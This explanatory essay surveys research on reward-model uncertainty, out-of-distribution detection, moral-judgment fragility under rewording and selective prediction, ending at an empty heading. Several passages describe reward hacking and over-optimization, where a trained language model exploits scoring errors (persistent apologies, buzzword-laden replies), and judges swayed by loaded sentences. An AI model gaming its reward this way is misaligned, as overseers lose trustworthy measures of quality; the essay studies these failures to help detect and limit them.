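If five reward models score a reply 1.8, 1.9, 2.0, 2.1 and 2.2, the average is 2.0 and the standard deviation is 0.16. If they score it −1.0, 0.5, 3.0, 3.5 and 4.0, the average is still 2.0 but the standard deviation is 2.15. Researchers hope that models trained on the same data will agree about replies similar to that data and differ on unfamiliar ones, where the data does not determine the score.

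Here too, a difference in the overall level of scores can make two models seem to disagree when they don't. One may score everything three points higher than the other and still give identical verdicts. *RewardUQ* (2026), a comparison of methods for estimating reward models' uncertainty, handles this by adding a term to the training loss that keeps scores centered around zero.

*RewardUQ* also shows how to turn disagreement into a rule for abstaining. Each score gets an interval, and the judge gives a verdict only if the two replies' intervals don't overlap. If the scores are 2.0 and 0.6, each plus or minus 0.5, the plausible difference ranges from 0.4 to 2.4. The chance that a person prefers the first reply is then between 60% and 92%, so the judge can choose it. If the margin were 0.8, the intervals would overlap and the judge would abstain.

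That comparison tested four methods, including two kinds of ensemble, and none was consistently best. The choice of starting model often mattered more than the choice of method, and larger models tended to be more overconfident. The comparison used existing datasets, so it can't show how well the methods would work while a language model is being trained against the reward model.

### What the energy score would catch

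LeVine and colleagues tested the energy score on their translated summaries. Its AUROC was 63% when only the prompt was translated, 73% when only the summaries were, and 77% when both were.

They also report a "false positive rate at 95%" of 60% when both were translated and about 71% in the other two cases, but they don't define the term, which has two common meanings. *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (Li, Lu and colleagues, 2025) uses it for the share of unfamiliar inputs that a detector accepts when its threshold accepts 95% of familiar ones. Other researchers use it for the share of familiar inputs that a detector wrongly flags when it catches 95% of unfamiliar ones. Random guessing would score 95% under either definition.

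Suppose 100 out of 10,000 inputs have had both their prompt and summaries translated. Under Li and colleagues' definition, the detector would flag 40 of the 100 along with 495 ordinary inputs, so only about one alarm in 13 would be correct. Under the other definition, it would catch 95 of the 100 but also flag almost 6,000 ordinary inputs. Either result would be close to unusable for a deployer, and this is the easiest of the three cases.

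A deployer can enforce an "English only" domain statement much better with standard language-identification software than by relying on the reward model's scores. Such software recognizes French, Spanish and German almost perfectly. General detectors are mainly useful for limits that nobody has thought to state or that are hard to check.

It also isn't clear that the deployer should flag all of these inputs. When only the prompt was translated, accuracy fell by just two points. Having a person review those cases would take a lot of work and prevent few mistakes.

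### Whether detectors measure the right thing

Li and colleagues argue that better formulas won't fix out-of-distribution detection. A detector should establish whether an input comes from a different distribution than the training data. Confidence measures how sure a model is of its label, and feature distance measures how unusual its internal representation of the input is. Neither is the same as being out-of-distribution, and the researchers think this mismatch causes errors that no adjustment can remove.

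Most of their evidence comes from image classifiers. They trained one to distinguish airplanes, cats and trucks and then showed it dogs. Its training had not required it to separate dogs from cats, so its features for the two overlapped almost entirely, and the Mahalanobis distance detected dogs with an AUROC of 54%. An ethical judge could have the same problem. A reward model trained on rude and polite replies might represent a polite lie in almost the same way as a polite truth, because its training did not require it to separate them.

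A classifier's confidence doesn't reliably show whether an input resembles its training data. Photographs containing several objects make a classifier less confident even when they are ordinary members of the training data, while some images from outside the training data receive very confident labels. Li and colleagues found that confidence was also unreliable for text. They tested a classifier that was 96% accurate at deciding whether one sentence follows from another on examples from two other datasets. With the threshold set to accept 95% of familiar examples, confidence-based detectors accepted over 95% of the examples from one dataset and over 92% from the other, about what random guessing would achieve.

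The argument also applies to ensembles. Disagreement among their models reflects uncertainty about which model best fits the training data, which shrinks as the data grows. With unlimited data from the same source, the models would agree almost perfectly, but there would still be unfamiliar inputs.

A tempting alternative is to estimate how probable a text is under the training distribution and flag improbable ones. Li and colleagues object that the odds also depend on what the other inputs look like. By Bayes' rule,

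$$\frac{P(\text{other source} \mid x)}{P(\text{training source} \mid x)} = \frac{p(x \mid \text{other source})}{p(x \mid \text{training source})} \times \frac{P(\text{other source})}{P(\text{training source})}$$

The training data can help estimate only the denominator of the first fraction on the right. To estimate the other terms, a deployer needs some idea of what other inputs might arrive and how often. A detector for French text works so well because it relies on such an idea, which is also why it would not help against jailbreak prompts in English.

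The best reply is that, as with the film-review classifier, a deployer needs to know whether the verdict will be wrong, and uncertainty may be a better guide to that than whether the input comes from the training distribution. SNLI, one of the two text datasets on which the detectors failed, has the same task and the same three labels as the training data, so a good classifier should be confident on many of its examples. Li and colleagues partly agree, saying that when inputs change only mildly, it may be better to build models that handle them than to flag them.

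Xu and colleagues provide evidence for the reply. They trained a reward model on 6,766 comparisons and computed an uncertainty for each new pair of replies, which grows as the pair's features move away from the training data:

$$u = \sqrt{1 + \lambda\,\phi^{\top}\Sigma\,\phi}$$

Here *φ* is a transformed version of the features, *Σ* is large in directions that the training data rarely covered, and *λ* is a constant. On two benchmarks unlike the training data, the reward model's accuracy fell as this uncertainty rose. The researchers then sent the most uncertain pairs to DeepSeek-R1, a much larger language model, to judge. Sending the most uncertain 42.5% of RewardBench pairs raised accuracy from 87.3% to 91.6%, while sending the same number of random pairs raised it to 89.1%.

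The results on harmful requests are weaker. On RewardBench's safety items, choosing pairs by uncertainty raised accuracy from 89.4% to 90.0%, but choosing them at random raised it to 91.6%. On RM-Bench's safety items, choosing by uncertainty did better, with 92.7% compared with 91.6% for random choice. These differences are small enough to be mostly chance. DeepSeek-R1 alone scored only 91.1% on the RewardBench safety items, so there was little to gain by consulting it. The threshold also applied to all subjects at once, so it may have selected fewer safety items than random choice did.

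The reply works when uncertainty predicts errors, but a deployer can't assume that it will. The reward model made errors on the lightly scrambled summaries without its confidence dropping enough, and the same might happen with a polite lie. The sensible test is to collect verdicts from the setting where the judge will work, have people mark the wrong ones, and measure how many of those the detector flags. Some tests described later can control the rate of false alarms, but that rate doesn't show how many errors the detector misses.

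### How training pushes replies out of the domain

Unfamiliar inputs also arise when developers train a language model to produce replies that score well, because this training pushes it toward replies that the reward model scores incorrectly.

Choosing the highest-scoring reply from a large sample can make a reward model's rare errors common. Suppose one reply in 1,000 has a quirk that causes the reward model to wrongly score it above any normal reply. A test on 500 pairs of typical replies would include about one such reply, so the error would barely affect measured accuracy. But if a developer samples several replies to a prompt and keeps the one with the highest score, the chance of keeping an overrated reply is 1% with 10 samples and 63% with 1,000.

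Reinforcement learning, the standard method for training a language model on these scores, has a similar effect because it makes high-scoring replies more likely at each step. *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026) describes a reward model that had accidentally learned to give high scores to replies containing apologies. The language model came to apologize persistently, and training collapsed. Apologies often appear in considerate replies, so this reward model could have done well on ordinary test pairs.

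*Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) summarizes a 2023 study in which Gao, Schulman and Hilton used a stronger "gold" reward model in place of human judges and trained a weaker one to imitate it. As they optimized replies against the weaker model, the gold model's scores could eventually fall, which researchers call over-optimization. This happened with both reinforcement learning and picking the best of several samples. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) uses the term "reward-model generalization gap" for the difference between how well a reward model predicts preferences on the replies it learned from and on the optimized ones. Benchmark accuracy doesn't measure this gap unless the benchmark includes replies from the optimized model.

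More comparisons of the original kind might not close the gap. Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama (2025) explain in *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that a reward model usually can't match human preferences everywhere, so training finds the best compromise for the replies in its data. Once the language model writes different replies, a different compromise would be best, but even unlimited data from the old replies would lead to the old compromise.

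This is covariate shift in the strict sense, because the replies change but people's preference between any two of them doesn't. That makes it easier to correct than the firefighter case.

### Limiting the shift

The usual precaution is to penalize the language model for moving away from its starting point. Instead of maximizing the score alone, developers maximize

$$\text{average score} - \beta \times D_{\text{KL}}(\text{new model} \,\|\, \text{starting model})$$

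The second term, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how much the two models' replies differ, and *β* sets the strength of the penalty. Under this objective, the ideal new model gives each reply a probability proportional to its starting probability times $e^{r/\beta}$.

Suppose a reply initially appears once in 1,000 times and the reward model scores it 10 points above all the others. The ideal new model produces it 96% of the time if *β* is 1, but only 0.7% of the time if *β* is 5. The stronger penalty also slows genuine improvement. A reply that rightly scores two points higher becomes 7.4 times as likely relative to the others when *β* is 1, but only 1.5 times as likely when *β* is 5.

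This penalty comes closer than any other common method to enforcing a reward model's domain during training, because the replies that people compared usually come from the starting model. But it only limits how far replies can move from the starting model's and does not ensure that the reward model judges them correctly, so it gives no protection against an overrated reply that was common from the start.

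Ackermann and colleagues instead update the reward model as the replies change. They retrain it on the original comparisons but give each one a weight:

$$w = \frac{\pi_{\text{new}}(y_1 \mid x)\;\pi_{\text{new}}(y_2 \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{start}}(y_1 \mid x)\;\pi_{\text{start}}(y_2 \mid x)}$$

Here *π* is the probability that a model writes a given reply to the prompt. If the new model is three times as likely as the old one to write one reply and twice as likely to write the other, the comparison counts six times as much. This method needs no new labels, and the researchers report that it produced better language models on summarization and chatbot tasks. However, weighting can only emphasize comparisons people have already made. If none of those comparisons involved excessive apologies, reweighting can't teach the reward model about them. The researchers' guarantee also weakens in proportion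 to the largest weight, so it is weakest when the new model's replies have moved furthest from the training data.

Another approach is to lower a reply's score when an ensemble disagrees about it. Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, compare the common rules. Suppose eight of ten reward models give a reply 2 and the other two give it −3. The average is 1, which ignores the warning. Taking the lowest score gives −3, which lets a single bad model veto a good reply. Subtracting half the variance from the average gives about −1.2. They show that all three rules are special cases or approximations of a single formula,

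$$\tilde r = -\beta \log \text{average}\left(e^{-r/\beta}\right)$$

where a smaller *β* gives more weight to the lowest scores. Their paper is purely theoretical, and they note two practical problems. An estimate of the variance from only five models has a typical error of about 71%. More seriously, the models in an ensemble can share the same faults. If all ten have learned that apologies are good, they will agree, and no rule for combining their scores will help.

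Pan, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF*, focus on a training method that compares each reply's score with the average for a group of replies to the same prompt. In their example, a user asks for a brief, practical tip. A concise, useful reply scores 8, but a long one full of buzzwords and bold type scores 20 and raises the group average to 9. The useful reply is now below average, so the training method discourages it.

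They propose giving each score an interval and reducing the influence of replies whose intervals are wide. The reduction factor is

$$\frac{s^2}{s^2 + n_i^2}$$

where *s*² is the estimated variance of true quality in the group and *n*ᵢ² is the uncertainty in reply *i*'s score, also expressed as a variance. If *s*² is 9, a reply with an uncertainty of 1 keeps 90% of its influence, and one with an uncertainty of 81 keeps 10%.

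Pan and colleagues tested the intervals on three datasets, including one with ratings of how severe each reply's harm is. On the half of those replies with the narrowest intervals, the reward model's average error in predicting severity was 0.016, compared with 0.206 for an ordinary reward model on a random half. Judging from the reported figures, severity varied almost as much in the narrow-interval half as in the random half, so the narrow intervals don't seem to have picked out only harmless replies.

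This is the most encouraging result here on harmful content, but it comes from a fixed dataset. Pan and colleagues claim in their abstract that the method reduces reward hacking, in which language models exploit errors in the scores. However, their main experiments measure only predictions on existing replies, and they leave broader tests in live training to future work. They set the width of the intervals using examples from the training distribution, but the language model moves away from that distribution during training. They acknowledge that a severe shift could make the intervals unreliable.

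Xu and colleagues tested their method in live training, sending pairs to DeepSeek-R1 when the reward model was uncertain about them. On a test of general helpfulness, the resulting language model won 29.8% of comparisons when 18.3% of pairs were sent this way. It won 28.5% when a similar share was chosen at random, and 28.1% when none were sent. The gain is small, and the test didn't measure harmlessness. Xu and colleagues also suggest having people label the most uncertain pairs and adding those labels to the reward model's training data. Like retraining Delphi on users' queries, this would extend the domain to the replies the judge receives, but people would have to keep labeling as the language model's replies changed.

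## Moral judgments when the same act is described differently

A judge can also fail on text that closely resembles the text its developer tested it on. It may give opposite verdicts on two short, clear, everyday accounts of the same act because their wording differs.

A judge can go wrong in two ways when the wording of a case changes. In harmful sensitivity, the judge's verdict changes although people's would not, for example because an unpleasant but irrelevant story comes before the question. In harmful insensitivity, the judge's verdict stays the same although a small change would reverse people's. An example is a classifier that condemns a child for giving classmates cigarettes and still condemns her when they are candy cigarettes.

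### An irrelevant story before the question

Shaw, Hahn and colleagues (2026), in *Are Language Models Sensitive to Morally Irrelevant Distractors?*, put short stories before moral questions. They took 30 stories from a psychology database (ten pleasant, ten neutral and ten unpleasant) and rewrote them in the second person. In one unpleasant story, a foul-smelling drunk grabs your sleeve outside a train station. In a neutral one, you brush out an elaborate hairdo after a party. After each story, the word "Later" introduces the moral question.

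One set of questions had 687 clear choices between two actions, such as helping the victim of a hit-and-run or ignoring them. The table gives the average probability that each model chose the action that follows the moral rule at stake.

| Model | No story | Neutral story | Unpleasant story |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 96.2% | 75.7% | 66.5% |
| Qwen3-4B | 98.0% | 98.8% | 86.1% |
| Gemma-3-4B | 97.6% | 97.9% | 95.8% |
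| GPT-4.1 | 99.8% | 99.6% | 98.8% |

The paper's headline figure, a shift of over 30%, appears to be the drop of about 30 points for Llama, the smallest of the four models. A neutral story alone causes a drop of about 20 points, so most of the effect comes from having any story at all. Qwen's results are better evidence that the emotion matters, because a neutral story did not lower its score and an unpleasant one lowered it by 12 points. GPT-4.1, by far the most capable of the four, lost one point.

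These questions are worded "Which of the following would you do?", which isn't quite the question a judge answers. In one example of its written reasoning, Qwen treated an earlier story about a messy roommate as a clue to the user's mood, and so to what the user would probably do next. The story is relevant if the question is read that way.

Shaw and colleagues also tested verdicts on other people's behavior, where this excuse is weaker. They used 500 everyday situations from the Norm Bank, Delphi's training data, and put the story in the system prompt, the instructions a model receives before the user's message. Qwen's average probability for "It's wrong" rose from 12% to 33% after an unpleasant story and to 17% after a neutral one. GPT-4.1's rose from 29% to 33% after an unpleasant story and to 35% after a neutral one. Irrelevant text therefore affected GPT-4.1 too, but its emotional content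 doesn't explain the change.

The paper's largest shift was on 250 long posts from the Reddit forum that also supplied posts for ETHICS and *Scruples*. Without a story, Qwen judged the narrator alone to be in the wrong 49% of the time. This fell to 22% after a neutral story and 12% after an unpleasant one. The drop is surprising because unpleasant stories made Qwen harsher on the Norm Bank. A deployer who knew only the Norm Bank result would have corrected in the wrong direction.

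Telling the models to ignore irrelevant context did not reliably reduce the effect, and increased it for two of them. Letting a model reason before answering reduced the effect on clear choices but did not remove it. Images of things like garbage had a similar but much weaker effect, of about one percentage point at most.

### The same conflict in another voice

Van Nuenen and Sachdeva (2026), in *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models*, collected 2,939 posts from the same forum and had a language model rewrite each one in eleven ways. Four other models (GPT-4.1, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek V3 and Qwen2.5-72B) then gave about 129,000 verdicts on the rewritten posts. They could blame the narrator, the other party, both or neither, or ask for more information. Two reviewers checked 100 of the rewritten posts and agreed that all kept the core conflict.

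Small surface edits, such as removing a sentence or changing the weather, changed 7.5% of verdicts. That is no more than chance variation, because the models gave a different verdict about 8% of the time when they judged an unchanged post again. Retelling the post in a different voice changed 24.3% of verdicts, ranging from 17% for GPT-4.1 to 30% for Qwen. For 38% of the dilemmas, verdicts stayed the same after the surface edits but changed with the voice.

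Retelling the posts in the third person, with the narrator called "the main person", changed 27% of verdicts. Retelling them in the first person changed 21%, even though the original posts were already in the first person. The first-person retelling removed the forum's own vocabulary and ended by asking "Am I at fault?" A domain statement that covers "first-person accounts" would include both the original posts and these retellings, but the judge would give the two versions different verdicts for about one post in five.

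The voice may not explain all of this, because Van Nuenen and Sachdeva say they tailored the judging instructions to each format, and another of their experiments shows that instructions also affect verdicts. On 100 unchanged posts, moving the same instructions from the user's message to the system prompt changed 22.5% of verdicts, and asking for the explanation before the verdict changed 22.8%. When the instructions moved, Claude changed 11% of its verdicts and GPT-4.1 changed 39%, although GPT-4.1 was the most consistent of the four models when nothing changed.

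Some of the rewritten posts added a sentence meant to influence the model. In one post, a man questions his girlfriend's decision to drink tea, because caffeine has often made her anxious. Three of the four models blamed nobody. When the post ended with "I don't think I did anything wrong here" instead of a question, three of the four blamed him. The sentence adds nothing about what he did to her, but some readers would take it as a sign of how he treats her. We would need to ask people about both versions to know whether this is harmful sensitivity.

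*How Does Thinking Mode Change LLM Moral Judgments?* (Madur, 2026) tested five newer models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.5, on 100 scenarios, with extended reasoning off or minimal and then with it on. Ten of the scenarios came in two wordings. Each model gave the same verdict to both wordings in nine or ten of the ten pairs. This fits the finding that surface edits do little, but ten pairs is a very small sample. A model that changed its verdict on a quarter of all such pairs would still have about a 6% chance of giving matching verdicts on all ten.

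Switching on extended reasoning changed 1% of verdicts for Claude and Gemini, 6% for GPT-5.5, 8% for DeepSeek and 9% for Qwen. These figures are hard to compare, because Claude produced an average of 33 tokens (word fragments) of reasoning per answer and Qwen 2,639. Disagreements between the models were concentrated in 21 scenarios, where their agreement was close to chance. Reasoning may have narrowed those disagreements a little, but the evidence is weak. The study includes no human verdicts, so it can't show whether reasoning moved the models toward people's judgments or only toward one another's.

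Van Nuenen and Sachdeva found that reasoning models also changed their verdicts an average of 19% of the time when the instructions changed. When a model rechecked its conclusion in its written reasoning under every version of the instructions, its verdicts agreed across all versions 38% of the time, compared with 76% when it never rechecked. Rechecking is probably a sign that the dilemma is difficult rather than a cause of the instability, because it tended to happen on the same dilemmas whichever model was judging.

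### Small changes that should reverse the verdict

Researchers test for harmful insensitivity with a contrast set, made by slightly editing existing test items, ideally in ways that change the right answer. Fitzgerald (2024), in *Some Issues in Predictive Ethics Modeling*, made one for Moral Stories, a dataset of short narratives in which someone follows or breaks a social norm. The classifier tested was a version of RoBERTa, like the ETHICS classifier that steered agents through text games, and it labeled 99.6% of the original test items correctly.

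On 188 stories that Fitzgerald had edited to reverse the correct label, accuracy fell to 51.6%. The baseline for this score is close to zero rather than chance, because a classifier that didn't respond to the edits would have given nearly all these stories their old labels. This classifier therefore responded to roughly half of the edits. It responded to 71% of changes to the setting but only 6 of 23 changes to an object, such as the switch to candy cigarettes.

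Fitzgerald also tested the same classifier for harmful sensitivity by adding loaded wording that should not have changed the label. One altered story says that Sam "behaves morally" by shooting a man who took his parking space. Accuracy on 328 such stories was 72%. It was lower for hints (59%) than for open statements (77%), possibly because some hints change the story. Fitzgerald contrasts throwing away children's clothes with throwing away clothes that could have gone to poor children. The second phrase suggests that the person could easily have donated the clothes, which many people would hold against him or her.

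Changing the characters' names or genders, a common test of robustness, did not affect the classifier's accuracy, but the classifier failed other robustness tests badly. A developer who had run only that test would have reported that the classifier was very stable.

One person wrote and labeled the contrast set, and some of its categories are tiny. Few developers would now choose this kind of classifier. Newer models do much better on edits like these, and GPT-4.1 lost only 1.5 points on similar edits to ETHICS scenarios. But most benchmarks still contain no such pairs, so a high score on them can't rule out this failure.

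### Changes that move people too

Both kinds of failure are defined by comparison with people, whose verdicts also depend on how a case is presented. Many people who would refuse to smuggle illegal medicine for a stranger would do it for their own child. A judge should change its verdict in the same cases as people do, and by about as much.

Sauter and Schirmer (2026), in *On the Context Sensitivity of LLM Moral Judgment*, tested this with 302 dilemmas in which one of two actions breaks a moral rule. They wrote up to three variations of each dilemma, which spelled out the benefits of breaking the rule, described the victims' suffering vividly, or replaced a stranger with a relative or friend. They asked 22 models about each version 60 times, varying the question format and the order of the options so that neither would affect the result.

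Nearly all the models became more likely to break the rule, usually by 5 to 15 percentage points. Models that strongly favored the rule in the original dilemma shifted about as much as the others, so a developer can't assume that a judge that is strict on the original cases will stay as strict when the context changes.

In a survey of 132 people on 20 of the dilemmas, people's judgments shifted about as much as the models' did. However, people responded most to relationships (12 points), then to suffering (11), and least to consequences (8), while most models responded most to consequences. GPT-4o-mini matched people's preference on 65% of the original dilemmas, but its shifts correlated only loosely with theirs (0.28 to 0.50). OpenHermes, a much weaker model, matched people on only 35% of the originals, yet its shifts for consequences and suffering correlated more strongly with people's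 (0.52 and 0.61).

These correlations are rough. If the participants were spread evenly, about 33 of them judged each version of each dilemma. The measured shift for a single dilemma then has a typical error of up to 12 points, about as large as the average shift. With errors this large, even a perfect model would show a low correlation. The survey is better evidence that models and people respond to different things on average than it is of how particular models rank.

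Sauter and Schirmer could also raise or lower a model's sensitivity by adjusting its internal activations. They suggest that a legal system might need less sensitivity and a personal assistant more. If so, the right amount depends on where the judge is used, and the developer would have to specify the intended setting in the domain statement.

### Firm verdicts where people hesitate

When people are undecided, the best prediction of their judgment is that they are undecided. In *Who Gets the Kidney?*, Dickerson, Hosseini and colleagues (2026) studied this using choices between two patients who need the only available kidney and differ in features such as age, drinking habits and number of dependents. They compared the answers of models such as GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Haiku and Gemini 2.5 Pro with those of people who had faced the same choices in earlier studies.

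In clear cases, where one patient had the advantage in every respect, the models nearly always agreed with people. In cases designed to be controversial, most models often chose the patient that most people did not choose. The models' answers also varied much less than people's. Across 14 choices, 17% of people's answers went against the majority, while each model gave a minority answer only 0.2 to 6% of the time over 60 runs.

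The researchers then added the option of flipping a coin. People used it fairly evenly across the choices, but the models hardly ever used it. Claude chose it more often than the other models did, but still much less often than people. Dickerson and colleagues also replaced the coin flip with other answers, such as that both patients deserve the kidney, that they are too similar, or that more information is needed. The models rarely chose those either, so the wording of the option alone didn't explain why they so rarely expressed indecision.

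Training on human decisions helped only partly. Four open models learned from 3,960 decisions by 132 people, some of which were to flip a coin. After training, the models did choose the coin flip, but in over 60% of those cases the person had chosen a patient. They also missed over 75% of people's coin flips. Some of these errors are unavoidable, because the model sees a description of the patients but nothing about the person deciding, and two people can respond differently to the same pair. Predicting the share of people who would flip a coin, as *Scruples* allows for verdicts on anecdotes, would be a fairer task and give a more useful output.

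The judge's own indecision is almost useless to a deployer for finding contested cases. Adding "can't decide" to the list of answers is easy, but a judge that never picks it will send no cases to a person.

### More consistent without being more accurate

Consistency is easy to measure and needs no human labels, but it is not a reliable sign of good judgment. *Consistency Is Not Validity* (De Kuthy Meurers, Parisi and Bohnet, 2026), a Google DeepMind paper from October, describes a model that became more consistent in one respect while its judgment did not improve.

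A small model, Gemma-4 4B, wrote eight arguments about each of 156 dilemmas from classic novels, arguing from the viewpoint of an assigned ethical theory. The same model then compared the arguments in pairs, and training rewarded the ones it preferred. This training did not target consistency directly. The researchers hoped that a model that learned to argue well would also judge well.

After training, the model wrote "must" and "should" more often and hedged less. It was also more reliable by one measure. When the researchers reversed the order of the two options in ambiguous dilemmas, its choice changed in 6.6% of cases, down from 14.3% before training.

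Other tests showed no such improvement. When given both sides' versions of the same conflict, the model sided with each narrator in turn in 45.3% of cases before training and 44.0% after. The rate at which it accepted a questionable assumption in the user's question rose from 5.2% to 7.5%, and its accuracy at identifying the moral of a fable fell from 56.5% to 53.4%. De Kuthy Meurers and colleagues warn that consistency checks would hide this risk, because such a model would pass them more easily than before.

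The improvement also didn't carry over to the model's other role, comparing two arguments written by people. Swapping the order of the arguments changed its preference 29.9% of the time before training and 38.5% after. A model's consistency on one task is therefore weak evidence of its consistency on another.

The evidence comes from one small model, trained once in each of three ways, though all three runs showed the same pattern. The drop in accuracy on fables is small. The result shows that a model can become more consistent without judging better, so consistency can't be used as a substitute for good judgment. It doesn't show that consistency is bad or that training for it never improves judgment.

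### Conditions that a domain statement needs

A developer might state that a judge is valid for short, first-person accounts of everyday acts on which people agree. The story about candy cigarettes and the choice about the hit-and-run victim are both short, everyday and clear. The original Reddit posts and one of the two retellings are in the first person. A detector of unusual text would probably not flag most of these inputs. Surface conditions like length and subject are necessary, but they can't guarantee that the verdict will hold.

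Disagreement between two versions of the same account gives a minimum for how often the judge is wrong. If people would give both versions the same verdict, then whenever the judge's two verdicts differ, at least one of them must be mistaken. So

$$\text{average error rate over the two versions} \;\ge\; \frac{\text{share of verdicts that change}}{2}$$

In van Nuenen and Sachdeva's experiment, a change of voice altered 24.3% of verdicts. If people would judge both versions alike, at least one verdict in each changed pair is wrong, so the average error rate is at least 12%, whichever group's judgments are used as the standard. Reviewers confirmed that the conflict was the same in both versions, but nobody asked a panel of people for verdicts on both. The share of changed verdicts doesn't set a maximum error rate, because a judge that never changes its verdict could still be wrong every time.

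A better domain statement would therefore describe the judge's behavior as well as its inputs. It could report how often verdicts change when an account is retold in another voice, and how accurate the judge is on pairs of nearly identical accounts that deserve opposite verdicts. It should also give the full prompt, including where the instructions go and what may come before the account. In the kidney study, the prompts normally included the models' earlier choices. When the researchers removed these, Claude 3.5 Haiku preferred a different patient in 36% of the pairs.

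Some of these conditions are easy to enforce. A deployer can fix the prompt and start a new conversation for every case, so that earlier stories and verdicts don't affect later ones. Shaw and colleagues also suggest cutting each input down to the core facts before giving it to the judge. This would remove the drunk at the train station, but it requires knowing which facts matter, and a careless summary might leave out that the cigarettes were candy.

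"Clear" is a different kind of condition because software can't check it from the text. Someone has to predict whether people would agree, and the models in the kidney study made firm choices whether or not people agreed.

### Rewording as a check in use

The graph built around Delphi exposes contradictions in Delphi's verdicts. A deployer could do the same for any judge by having a language model reword each input a few times and running the judge on every version. If the verdicts differ, the case goes to a person. This needs no labels or access to the judge's internals, and it could supplement a confidence threshold.

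Van Nuenen and Sachdeva's results suggest that small surface edits to an account reveal little more than running the judge again on the same text. Retelling the account in a different voice is more informative, but the rewriting model may change a fact that matters.

Running the judge repeatedly on the original text is cheaper to set up and also tells the deployer something. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva ran each model 15 times on 200 posts and measured how spread out its verdicts were with the normalized entropy:

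$$NE = -\frac{1}{\log K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} p_k \log p_k$$

Here *K* is the number of possible verdicts, which is five, and *p*ₖ is the share of runs that gave verdict *k*. If all the runs agree, the result is 0. If 10 of 15 give one verdict and 5 give another, it is about 0.40. At 0.40, a rewritten version of the post had a 35 to 55% chance of getting a different verdict, compared with 15 to 25% at 0.05. Repeated runs can therefore identify many fragile verdicts, although even verdicts that were quite stable across runs changed fairly often when the post was rewritten.

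Suppose the judge gives a wrong verdict, and the rewording check uses three independent rewordings, each with probability *p* of producing the same mistake. The check misses the mistake if all three repeat it, which happens with probability *p*³. If the mistake depends heavily on wording and *p* is 50%, the check misses it 12.5% of the time. If the judge makes the mistake in 95% of wordings, the check misses it 86% of the time. The check can also raise false alarms. If each rewording has an 8% chance of changing a correct verdict, the check will wrongly flag 22% of correct verdicts.

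The check can therefore catch a judge that responds to wording it should ignore, but it will rarely catch one that misses a detail that matters. If a classifier ignores the word "candy", it will probably condemn the child in every version that mentions candy cigarettes. Rewording also can't supply a missing fact, such as that the person breaking into a building is a firefighter. The check will rarely flag a contested case if the judge consistently gives the same answer, as the models did with the kidneys. None of these experiments measures how many of a judge's disagreements with people the check would find, so a deployer would have to test that on labeled cases from the setting where the judge will be used.

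A deployer can catch some of the mistakes a judge makes consistently by having the conflict retold from the other party's side and checking whether the judge now favors that party. De Kuthy Meurers and colleagues' model would have failed this check in over 40% of cases, while passing the test of reversed options more than 90% of the time. The retelling has to keep the facts the same, but a narrator's account often leaves out what the other party would have said. For other acts, the deployer can write edits that ought to reverse the verdict, but someone has to confirm that people would reverse it too. This is practical when testing a judge before release but much harder for every new input.

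Developers may also want to train a judge to pass these checks by giving every rewording the same verdict. The judge would then contradict itself less, but it could do so by repeating its mistakes more consistently. That would raise *p* in the calculation above, and the check would miss more of the remaining mistakes.

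## Judges that abstain to keep a promised rate of agreement

A rewording check catches some unstable verdicts but doesn't measure how often the remaining ones match people's judgments. In selective prediction, the judge abstains when its confidence falls below a threshold, which the deployer sets so that the remaining verdicts agree with people at a chosen rate, such as 90%. Several recent methods for language-model judges mathematically guarantee that rate, but only for cases from the same source as the calibration set. They can't detect when a new case comes from somewhere else.

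### Trading coverage for accuracy

The idea goes back to the engineer C. K. Chow, who studied it in 1957 and set out the best rule for abstaining in *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff* (1970). In its simplest form, the rule is to abstain when the expected cost of a wrong verdict exceeds the cost of a human review. If a wrong verdict does $10 of damage and a review costs $1, the judge should abstain whenever its chance of being wrong is above 10%.

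It is hard to assign a numerical penalty to a wrong moral verdict, so a deployer may prefer to set a maximum error rate instead. *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers* (2021) defines the best strategy as the one with the highest coverage that keeps the selective risk below that maximum.

El-Yaniv and Wiener (2010), in *On the Foundations of Noise-free Selective Classification*, give formulas for both quantities:

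$$\text{coverage} = E[g(X)], \qquad \text{selective risk} = \frac{E[\ell(f(X),Y)\,g(X)]}{E[g(X)]}$$

Here *g* is 1 if the judge gives a verdict and 0 if it abstains, and *ℓ* is 1 if the verdict *f*(*X*) differs from the right label *Y* and 0 if it matches. The table extends the earlier example, in which the judge gave verdicts on 700 of 1,000 inputs and 35 of those verdicts were wrong.

| Confidence required | Verdicts | Wrong verdicts | Coverage | Selective risk |
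|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1,000 | 110 | 100% | 11% |
| 0.8 | 700 | 35 | 70% | 5% |
| 0.95 | 300 | 6 | 30% | 2% |

Raising the threshold from 0.5 to 0.8 sends 300 cases to people and prevents 75 mistakes, or one for every four cases reviewed. Raising it from 0.8 to 0.95 sends them another 400 cases but prevents only 29 more mistakes, or one for every 14.

El-Yaniv and Wiener also show that a judge can avoid mistakes altogether if it gives a verdict only when every rule that fits the training data would give the same one. But for some common types of classifier, such a judge would have to abstain on everything when given some kinds of data. Their analysis also assumes that an unknown rule determines the right label for each case, which fails when two people label the same story differently. A developer of an ethical judge can therefore realistically promise only to limit the rate of disagreement.

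### The guarantee in *Trust or Escalate*

Jung, Brahman and Choi (2024), in *Trust or Escalate*, apply selective prediction to language models that choose the better of two texts. Their guarantee is

$$P(\text{verdict matches people} \mid \text{confidence} \ge \lambda) \ge 1-\alpha$$

with probability at least 1 − *δ*. The deployer chooses *α*, the highest acceptable rate of disagreement, and the method finds the threshold *λ*.

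The second number, *δ*, is needed because the calibration set is a random sample and may contain unusually easy cases. If many deployers each collect their own calibration set and choose 10% for both *α* and *δ*, at least 90% of them should get a threshold at which the judge agrees with people at least 90% of the time. The others may get a lower rate of agreement without knowing it.

When several people have labeled a case, agreement with people means agreement with the majority. In one of the paper's examples, the judge picks the summary that 60% of annotators preferred, and this counts as full agreement. A judge with a 90% agreement guarantee could therefore give firm verdicts on contested cases and still meet that guarantee, as long as it sided with the majority.

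### Testing the thresholds

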